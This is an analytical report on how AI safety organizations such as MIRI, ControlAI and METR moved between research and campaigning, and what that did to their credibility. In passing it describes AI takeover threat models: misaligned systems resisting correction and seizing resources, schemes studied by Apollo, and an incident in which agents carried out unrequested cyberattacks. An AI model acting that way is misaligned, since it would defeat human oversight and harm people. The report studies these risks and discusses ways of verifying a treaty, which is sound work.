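# Campaigning and research credibility in AI safety organizations

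## Research, advocacy and campaigning: the terms and the organizations

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Its oldest organizations began with research, but since about 2023 several of them have also campaigned, meaning that they have made an organized, sustained effort to win a specific policy or change public opinion. The policies they want include a worldwide ban on building the most powerful AI. Critics worry that campaigning can bias the research, or make outsiders doubt it even when it is sound. Campaigners answer that people who understand a danger ought to warn others. Climate scientists have argued over the same issue for years, and much of the useful evidence comes from studies of them.

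Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment is a problem because developers train modern systems by rewarding the behavior they want, rather than writing in goals by hand, and a system can earn those rewards without adopting the intended goals. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, warns that superficial attempts at alignment can leave a system flattering or deceiving people.

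The argument that AI could cause human extinction starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Suppose such a system has a goal its makers did not intend. Staying switched on and acquiring money, computers and influence would help it achieve that goal, whatever it is, so it would have reason to resist correction and compete with people for resources. Humans would then face an opponent that plans better than they do, and could die out as a side effect of its projects.

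The field is divided over how likely this is. METR writes that humanity could lose control of such systems because decision-makers miss the danger, or because they see it but fail to coordinate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, calls extinction the default outcome and believes that companies will build smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment. Much of the disagreement is about whether clear warning signs will appear while people can still correct a system. People who expect such signs have reason to build better tests, while doubters have reason to ask for a stop.

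### The organizations

MIRI is the oldest of the seven organizations at the center of the dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first to make smarter-than-human AI arrive sooner. Within about three years it had turned to alignment. According to MIRI's own history, it did technical research long before it shifted to public communication in 2023. Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2022, also started with alignment research. Its sister group ControlAI has always been an advocacy organization rather than a technical laboratory. Leahy now directs ControlAI's US work.

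The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, does both research and advocacy. Its mission statement, in *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, covers safety research, building the field of researchers, and advocacy for safety standards. CAIS started with research and later added a separate lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, has funded research by others but has never been mainly a research body. FLI's *Our mission* lists policy development and advocacy among its main activities. Its staff of more than 20 work mostly in policy, outreach and grantmaking teams, according to FLI's *About us*.

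METR and Apollo Research do technical work and do not campaign. Both are third-party evaluators, outside organizations that test an AI company's models, often before release. METR started by measuring what AI agents can do on a computer, and now also studies whether agents might act in ways no human intended and whether anyone would notice. Apollo works on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Both depend on privileged access, which is access to models, internal data or staff that a company does not give the public. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes the most far-reaching case so far, a 2026 pilot in which six people from Apollo work inside OpenAI for four months and prepare two public reports on what they find.

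### Four ways of seeking influence

Advocacy is the use of one's expertise to recommend a policy to the public or to officials through ordinary channels. It goes further than science communication, since a scientist can explain a result without asking anyone to act on it. An organization can advocate without running a campaign. In a typical case from AI safety, Apollo Research shared policy recommendations with the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023. Apollo's *An Overview Of Our Current Governance Efforts* contains a more detailed example, a blueprint for a national system for tracking AI incidents. The blueprint borrows from practice in nuclear power, aviation and biosafety.

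Lobbying is advocacy aimed at specific legislation, and US tax law limits how much of it a charity may do. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) counts an organization as lobbying when it contacts legislators or their staff, or urges the public to contact them, to propose, support or oppose legislation. This definition excludes much that an ordinary reader would call lobbying. Educational meetings about policy questions do not count, and neither does pressing a government agency to write a rule, because agency rules are not legislation. An example of lobbying from AI safety is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. A California State Senate press release lists the CAIS Action Fund as one of the bill's three sponsors, and KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, described the fund as the lobbying arm of CAIS. Governor Gavin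 Newsom vetoed the bill.

Campaigning differs from research and advocacy in its persistence. ControlAI's work with legislators is the clearest example. The group describes its method as meeting everyone relevant in the democratic process and asking them to act, "systematically and repeatedly." In Britain it began by contacting every lawmaker cold, and a year later it counted more than 110 who recognized superintelligence as a national security threat. In the United States, it reports over 100 briefings for members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and more than 195,000 messages from citizens to their elected officials. The meetings may matter more than the volume of mail. An Effective Altruism Forum analysis, *How effective is ControlAI’s parliamentary outreach?*, attributes only about five to ten of the parliamentary signatures on the group's statement to the more than 10,000 emails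 sent by British subscribers.

Campaigns usually include some lobbying. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* announced that the group had written a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the UK, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. The bill would create new criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Bills that individual members introduce without government backing very rarely become law, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. This one is more likely to produce publicity and a public list of supporters.

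Activism is direct public action for change, such as protest or civil disobedience. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic to demand that it stop racing to build more powerful systems. The boundaries between activism, advocacy and campaigning are not settled. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) draws its main distinction between advocacy through conventional channels and activism in public, and counts campaigns as activism. By that distinction, ControlAI's briefings would be advocacy and a march would be activism, although both can serve one campaign. The distinction matters for applying findings from climate science to AI safety, because an experiment about a scientist who gets arrested may reveal little about one who briefs a senator.

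The demands also need separate names. A pause is a temporary stop to the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day. A halt lasts until stated conditions are met, and a ban is a legal prohibition. MIRI wants a halt until alignment is solved. Public usage is often looser than these definitions. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the statement FLI organized in October 2025 called for a "prohibition," but only until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, combines a ban on superintelligence with what they call a pause on advanced AI. Their pause would end only once a new federal regulator had clear rules in place, so it is closer to a halt.

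They also define superintelligence more broadly than most researchers do, including AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The British bill would instead restrict systems that can seriously damage national security by circumventing or overpowering the human authorities. People who favor "a ban on superintelligence" may therefore want to ban quite different systems.

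### Pielke's four roles

These terms sort activities by method. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of *The Honest Broker*, Roger Pielke (2007) instead sorted experts by how they affect the range of choices open to a decision-maker. He described four roles and called them ideal types, so a real organization may fit one loosely or move between several.

The pure scientist does research and has no wish to engage with policy. Pielke doubts that anyone can stay in this role for long, since funders expect their money to lead to something. MIRI came fairly close to it between 2013 and 2018. It worked on foundational mathematical problems and ran workshops about them, although it had chosen the problems for their bearing on alignment.

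The science arbiter answers factual questions that a decision-maker needs settled, and leaves the decision alone. METR fits this role because it publishes measurements to help the public, governments and companies make informed decisions. METR's *Why donate?* describes one example, the Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside those companies might operate outside human control. Even METR has gone beyond this role at times. It prototyped a way for developers to tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies on that model.

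The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option. ControlAI fits this description closely. It wants a global prohibition on superintelligence and declines to support measures that leave the extinction risk in place, even a moratorium on new AI data centers, which many people would see as a step toward that goal. In a later series also titled *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke calls issue advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy and says it is the role experts play most often.

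The honest broker of policy alternatives clarifies or adds to the options and leaves the choice to others. Pielke compares the role to a travel website, which shows a customer the available flights without picking one. None of the seven organizations has this as its purpose. The closest example in AI safety is probably the International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel reviews the risks and the available safeguards but recommends no particular policy. The fit is imperfect because part of that work is science arbitration, but the use of a panel matches Pielke's view that committees make better brokers than individuals, who all have their own biases and gaps.

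Pielke objects mainly to a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who poses as a pure scientist or an arbiter while using scientific authority to push a policy. He thinks this is the fastest way to politicize science, and that advocacy tends to crowd out honest brokering. By this standard, an organization that openly demands a ban has done nothing wrong. Organizations that publicly fill two roles are harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls for a prohibition on superintelligence and also publishes safety grades for AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. FLI is not a stealth advocate, since anyone who looks it up can see its position, but a reader may still wonder whether a body with no stake in the policy debate would have given the same grades.

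### Being objective and being seen as objective

That doubt could be about the grades themselves or only about how people receive them. Findings are objective to the degree that they do not depend on what the researcher wants to be true. Perceived objectivity is an audience's estimate of this, and it can be too low or too high. An audience may disbelieve a sound experiment run by a committed campaigner, or accept a slanted one from a researcher with an undisclosed financial interest.

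Credibility is how far an audience believes a source, judged by the source's expertise, honesty and good intentions. An audience can rate a source lower on one of these and not the others. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in the United States and Germany in which advocacy made a hypothetical climate scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. The claim that campaigning reduces credibility is too vague to test until someone specifies which part of credibility it reduces, and with which audience.

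Five audiences matter for AI safety organizations, and they judge by different evidence. The public can rarely check a technical result, so it judges largely by who is speaking and what they appear to want. Other researchers can read the methods and sometimes repeat the work. *Advocacy* (Messling, Lu and van Eck, 2025) argues that only a scientist's peers can assess objectivity through the scientific method. Its 47 interviewees, climate scientists and communicators in the United States and Britain, worried most about losing the trust of colleagues, who validate their research. In AI safety, even peers may be unable to check a result, because a test on an unreleased model is hard for anyone outside the company to repeat. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly allows for this by letting Apollo explain publicly what its reports can and cannot establish.

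Policymakers are a third audience, and many are new to the subject. ControlAI says it often meets lawmakers who had never heard of the risks of superintelligence. At first, these lawmakers have to rely on whoever briefs them. Other officials have expertise of their own, such as those at the European AI Office, which pays METR for technical help.

AI companies know their own models better than any outsider and have a commercial interest in what outsiders report about them. They also decide who gets privileged access. A company could consider an evaluator honest and still turn it away for campaigning against the company's business, so access alone is a poor measure of credibility. Funders decide which work happens at all. Some give to an organization because it campaigns, while others would stop giving if it did. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of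 the leading ones, partly to keep its research accurate, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out any payment that depends on the result.

The same act could thus raise an organization's standing with one audience and lower it with another, and an organization could lose standing even if its research stayed as good as before. This raises three questions about MIRI, Conjecture, CAIS and the groups around them. What happened to their research agendas after they began to campaign? Did they come to seem less objective, and to whom? Did AI companies give them or other critics less access?

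## Why some alignment researchers turned to campaigning

MIRI explained in two documents from 2024 why it put campaigning ahead of research. It argued that alignment research is very unlikely to succeed before companies build smarter-than-human AI, but that governments and the public became much more willing to listen after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It concluded that an organization that wants to prevent extinction should work on policy and communication first, because an international halt would give researchers the time they lack.

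In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that such policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. Showing that a halt is improbable therefore does not refute the argument. A critic has to show that the same people could do more good another way, or that the campaign does harm.

### How MIRI changed course

MIRI lost confidence in its research before it turned to campaigning. It began a new, engineering-heavy research program in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the program had "largely failed," since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for other plans. Even then it had more hope in some technical solution than in politics, because a worldwide ban seemed so obviously difficult to agree on and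 enforce.

MIRI's view of politics changed in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, which suggested that less time remained until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can match people across most mental work. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years. Outsiders also reacted better than MIRI had predicted. In March, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking participants for their probability of doom.

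In its January 2024 update, MIRI described a shift that had already happened. It listed policy, communications and research as its three objectives, and said that research would likely have a lower priority than the other two. In the communications strategy it published in May, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. As a fallback, it asked governments and AI companies to build an "off-switch," meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous development if they later decide to. By then MIRI had also ranked alignment research below technical governance research, which is technical work on how governments could monitor and enforce rules for AI.

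MIRI had only two people working on communications at the start of 2024. It expected to spend $5.6 million that year, near the bottom of its annual spending range for 2019 to 2023, so the new work did not at first come with a bigger budget.

### Whether alignment research could succeed in time

One reader of the January update, replying on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field debates, thought researchers might well solve alignment within ten years. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists once spent decades searching for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest, until Einstein dropped that assumption. If alignment is like that, the failure of one small school of thought is weak evidence about how hard the problem is.

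Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been arguing with MIRI since at least 2011, thought it had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and now seemed overconfident that nobody could. Dai put the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at about one half, with a similar chance of catastrophe even if alignment succeeded, and considered this more than enough to justify a pause. So a pause can make sense without MIRI's degree of pessimism, but moving people out of research is harder to justify without it, because at even odds a little more research could determine whether alignment succeeds.

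Rob Bensinger, who had long handled MIRI's communications, partly conceded the point. He was comfortable with the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, but said he would be much less keen on government intervention without it. He added that the public case could rest on the weaker claim that the problem is unsolved and experts have no agreed solution. Policymakers can check that fairly easily, whereas almost nobody can check that a solution is generations away.

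Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who replied to MIRI's communications strategy, rejected MIRI's account of the danger. He put the chance of doom this century below 20 percent, and understood several people at MIRI to put it above 80 percent without a global pause. His main complaint was that MIRI makes almost no predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, so nobody can find out early whether it is wrong. Several readers answered that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than the path to them, just as a chemist can often name the final state of a reaction without knowing the intermediate ones. Barnett replied that chemists base such forecasts on well-tested theory and data, and MIRI has neither for AI. Another commenter pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict where it will appear in the sky beforehand.

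Barnett's complaint seems fair to me as a reason to doubt figures like 80 percent.

 It is a much weaker reason to doubt that alignment remains unsolved, which is most of what Dai's case for a pause requires.

### What a halt would be for

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023, on the grounds that extra time only helps if someone uses it. He thinks the models of that period were too weak to teach anyone much about aligning dangerous ones, and compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

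This objection applies less to MIRI's proposed halt than to a six-month pause, because the halt would last until people understand the technology far better. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would first enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. One commenter on the update expected enhancement through embryo selection to take decades or generations, while another thought gene editing could work much sooner. If the slower estimate is right, governments would have to maintain a worldwide ban for longer than most arms control treaties have existed.

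People who expect ordinary researchers to use the time gained by a halt have a more conventional case for campaigning. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent if the world continues roughly as it is now, and at 7 percent under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He later raised the lower figure to about 19 percent. These are one forecaster's judgments, and part of the reduction comes from giving safety researchers time to get their work applied. On this view, a halt and a research program depend on each other, so a campaign that drove researchers away would undermine its own purpose.

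One commenter on MIRI's update said that its "giving up" had demoralized many young people who might have worked on the problem. Another had also found it demoralizing, but replied that an organization should do what it thinks will work and should not feign hope to keep others working. No one in the exchange offered numbers. Segerie reports that applications to AI safety training programs have multiplied many times over, so a large effect on the whole field is unlikely, but the field could still have lost a few unusually original people.

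### A research institute in politics

In a footnote to the January update, MIRI published an objection to its new strategy from Lisa Thiergart, a member of its staff. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term but thought MIRI had a greater comparative advantage in research. She wanted more technical work to support regulation, such as safety standards, and more staff for empirical research. She thought evidence-based arguments aimed at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected more from building consensus among researchers than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

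MIRI later moved partly toward her position by emphasizing technical governance research, but its communication style went against her advice. Several people had advised Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, to be more diplomatic and to save up status and credibility, but she declined. She wrote that many other organizations were already taking the cautious approach, and that some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private while saying something milder in public. She also thought that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and that a diluted message could never justify a measure as drastic as a shutdown.

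Duleba acknowledged that MIRI was new to this work and was probably making mistakes. She accepted that people might take MIRI less seriously or stop inviting it for a while, but expected its reputation for straight talking to survive. MIRI was risking its standing as an expert body to protect its reputation for honesty. It also limited itself to what it thought it could do well, so it would not organize protests or build alarming demonstrations of AI. It hoped to find spokespeople other than Yudkowsky.

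Experience elsewhere suggests that political skill can be learned. Segerie says that people with technical backgrounds often do very well in advocacy, especially alongside colleagues who know the institutions. He also describes how Samuel Buteau, working alone for ControlAI in Canada, got a cross-party group of members of parliament to sign a public statement, after which parliament held hearings on superintelligence. This rebuts the claim that technical people cannot do politics, but not Thiergart's objection, which was about what MIRI could do better than anyone else.

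### The dispute over the next person or dollar

MIRI's choice is now part of a wider argument about where AI safety should put additional people and money. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does advocacy, and tells readers to discount his view for that reason. He thinks the field already knows many useful measures that nobody enforces, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In his view, political will is missing because most of the people who make AI policy have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 percent of the total, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and roughly three who push for safety even when it puts them at some disadvantage. In 2023, 84 of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI were with industry.

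Segerie's best-known figure is about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It comes from a 2025 count by Jason Green-Lowe, then director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. Green-Lowe went through organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people by job title. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He arrived at 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates.

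The ratio holds up fairly well under different choices about whom to include. Green-Lowe left out his own staff of ten, and counting them as advocates lowers it to about 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and counting them as researchers raises the original figure to about 4. When he allowed for researchers who do some advocacy on the side, he got a little under 3. He did not publish the list of names, but he offered to share it with people with a legitimate reason to see it. He built it from public information that anyone could recheck. His organization was short of money at the time, which gave him a stake in the result.

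The bigger problem is that people apply the number too broadly. Green-Lowe counted only people who work on AI governance in the United States and deliberately excluded technical alignment researchers. Segerie's summary describes the ratio as one for US AI safety, which is broader than the count supports. The ratio has no direct bearing on whether MIRI should have moved from alignment research to campaigning.

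The ratio of researchers to advocates does not by itself show where the next person would do most good. Green-Lowe argues for more advocates because governance research mainly helps the people who talk to officials, so it is worth little when few people do that. Similarly, a full-time surveyor is useful to a building crew of a thousand but not to a crew of two. Segerie would like at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. But some research persuades officials directly. In every presentation he gives to policymakers, Segerie shows a study of AI agents that misbehave in staged tests. He also concedes that Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than all civil society groups together.

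*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* goes further.

In this 2026 forum post, the author argues that without regulation, only cautious companies adopt new safety measures. The measures slow them down, reckless competitors pull ahead, and the leading company ends up less careful than it would otherwise have been. This conclusion assumes that safety measures put a company at a disadvantage and that reckless companies ignore them. The author admits that either assumption could fail, and some safety techniques also make a product more reliable, which gives any company a reason to adopt them.

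The policy writer Anton Leicht opposes mass campaigning because he thinks it uses up expert credibility, which is scarce. He says officials listen to AI safety researchers because they seem knowledgeable and don't seem to have an agenda. Once the same people lead a movement, officials may treat them as another interest group. Dai had a related worry about MIRI, that any error in a large campaign would taint everyone who calls for a pause. Segerie concedes much of this from experience. CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because it seems like a serious organization, and he says that pure advocacy groups can get only so far in international institutions. But he thinks a mature field has some groups working inside institutions and others pressing from outside. Leicht doubts that moderates can keep their reputations separate from those of radicals.

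Campaigning can also backfire even when it raises awareness. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher whom Segerie cites, warns that alarm without concrete proposals can intensify the AI race, as when worries about AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Segerie thinks this risk has fallen because campaigners now have specific requests. In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, advocacy, policy and governance were the top priorities, so many people in the field seem to have moved toward his view.

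### The company leaders' calls for a slowdown

Governments and companies changed their positions on AI safety considerably in 2026. In May the US Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. In June Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. By late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier," urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reported that OpenAI chief executive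 Sam Altman had discussed the "need" to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He stated explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators.

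Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making it binding.

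These events support MIRI's belief that governments can come to take the danger seriously. They give much less support to the belief that governments will agree to a halt, since none of these steps stops anyone from training a more powerful model. MIRI's fallback has done better than its main demand. In June, Anthropic asked for an option to pause that closely resembles the off-switch MIRI requested in 2024. In November, however, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

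It is also unclear how much credit campaigners deserve. Amodei attributes his change of mind to events in AI, and he might have reached the same view even if MIRI had stayed with mathematics. MIRI argued in January 2024 that early policy work could matter later if a disaster short of extinction alarmed politicians. The past year fits that expectation, but it fits equally well with the view that alarming events would have moved governments without that work.

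Campaigners now disagree about what to ask for. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes focusing on getting individual companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Mowshowitz defends that approach in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), but notes that the practical differences are smaller than they look. Anthropic's first step toward a speed limit is to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop.

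Much of this disagreement stems from different estimates of how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects alignment to take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and concludes that the United States should pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

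## What happened to MIRI's research

MIRI still does research, but most of it is now about how governments could enforce a halt, and only a little is about how to align AI. According to its audited accounts, research made up 72 percent of spending in 2023 and 23 percent in 2025. MIRI dropped most of the older work because its leaders had stopped expecting results in time. Neither they nor the researchers who left have suggested that any finding embarrassed the campaign.

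### The end of the Agent Foundations team

MIRI spent about six years building communities interested in existential risk and clear reasoning, then turned in 2013 to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. Its researchers worked more with theorems than with real AI systems. They asked, for example, how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove, and how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. In 2017 MIRI added an engineering-heavy program, which had largely failed by the end of 2020. MIRI then began to scale back its alignment research as a whole, though the Agent Foundations team lasted another three and a half years.

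MIRI said in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it still supported various technical research programs but now put communication and policy first. It ended two of these programs within three months. In May it closed the Visible Thoughts Project, as Harlan (2024) announced in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter*. Since 2021 the project had offered a bounty of more than $1 million for a new kind of training data meant to get models to show more of their inner workings. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June.

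MIRI had considered keeping the team with a different focus, or offering it fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity lends its legal status to an independent group that has its own restricted funds. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, another research group. The leadership explained its choice only by saying that parting ways "made the most sense," but it did say why it had lost interest in the work. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and sponsored it internally, no longer expected this type of work to produce significant results soon enough. Money was probably not the main reason, since MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

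Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, described the same event more bluntly, writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. The internal decision had already taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications then took more. Supporters set up a network to raise money for several former members, but it received relatively little, and the researchers mostly had to apply for grants individually.

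One of those supporters had drafted an open letter against the split but, after talking with the team, decided that the researchers would be better off in their own organization, where they could raise money, choose their problems and control their budget without depending on leaders who had little hope for the work. Others thought the split would help both sides, because MIRI could take more controversial positions without affecting the mathematicians, and the mathematicians could approach funders who dislike MIRI's politics. This is a reasonable argument for separating research from a campaign, but it assumes that independent funding exists, and in this case the researchers received little of it.

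The split also seems at odds with MIRI's strategy. A halt is meant to buy time to solve alignment, so a critic asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor the people working on that problem. A MIRI employee answered that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it. The employee personally thought the world was better off with the research than without it, and expected MIRI to sponsor other alignment work in future.

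### What replaced it

Tax returns show how much the meaning of "research" has changed at MIRI. An earlier return, which Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reproduces, listed core alignment work, the Visible Thoughts Project and a machine learning team. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, describes the research team as working "in service of AI governance goals." The team's publications that year dealt with verifying international agreements and with what safety tests can establish.

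The new work comes from the Technical Governance Team. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out the team's agenda, about 400 research questions arranged around four scenarios. In the first, countries build an off-switch and eventually use it to halt frontier development. In the second, the US government runs a national project to develop advanced AI first and control it worldwide. In the third, governments regulate private companies lightly, much as they do today. In the fourth, a standoff, countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage.

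Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four risks: loss of control, misuse, war, and a harmful regime that becomes permanent. The halt is rated low on all of these except the last, which is rated medium. They rate light regulation high for loss of control and misuse, and the national project high for everything but misuse. These ratings are their own judgments, and they say the agenda concentrates on a halt because they think it is the most credible way to avoid extinction. They also acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy.

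The low rating for the risk of war is the most questionable. Six months later the team published a full draft treaty that would let members disrupt the development of superintelligence elsewhere if sanctions and other pressure failed. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in the sabotage scenario, partly because sabotage can escalate. Disruption by a coalition that includes both the United States and China may well be safer than sabotage between them, but it carries some of the same risk.

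*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains that draft. It relies on limiting the arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is low by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Because better algorithms can make up for less computing power, members would also restrict some AI research.

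Scher and colleagues concede that this would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think the alternative is worse. They also write that the political will for it does not exist.

In July 2026 the team had six papers at a workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, one of the field's main conferences. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes them. One catalogs ways to verify restrictions on AI research and lists whistleblower protection as the easiest to introduce. Another describes a way to detect training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on it. A third presents a design for keeping an encrypted record of everything that enters or leaves a data center. The others cover distributed training, ways governments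 could lose the ability to restrict AI, and exact checks of what a chip has computed.

### How one of the papers works

The paper on exact checks, which won the workshop's best paper award, addresses a practical problem for any treaty. Suppose two rival countries agree to keep running their existing AI models but not to train stronger ones. Each wants to know that the other's data centers are doing only what their operators declare. An inspector could pick past requests at random, run them again on trusted machines and compare the answers, but the answers often differ slightly even when everyone is honest.

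The cause is rounding. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into many parts and may combine them in different orders, so inspectors have had to accept approximate matches. A dishonest operator could exploit that tolerance to hide messages in a model's outputs, or to run undeclared work and blame the discrepancies on noise.

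Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested how much of this noise is really random. The experiments used standard, unmodified software on rented NVIDIA chips. Cankaya kept the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work between chips, and batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together) constant. Repeated runs then matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards of the same type. The exceptions came from a few routines that add partial sums in whatever order they arrive, which most current software for running models avoids.

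Batch size can even help an inspector. Changing the number of requests in a batch often slightly altered the answer to the first request, but changing the content of the other requests never did. An operator who adds undeclared requests to a batch may therefore leave a trace in the declared answers. This doesn't always work, because batch size stopped making a difference when the chip was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens (word fragments).

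Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, so that an inspector would not need identical hardware. NVIDIA's chips approximate exponentials in their own way, so Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through one of the circuits that do this and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the program exactly matched four types of chip on one of the model's two main building blocks. On the other, it matched all 71 million intermediate values for a 4,000-token text.

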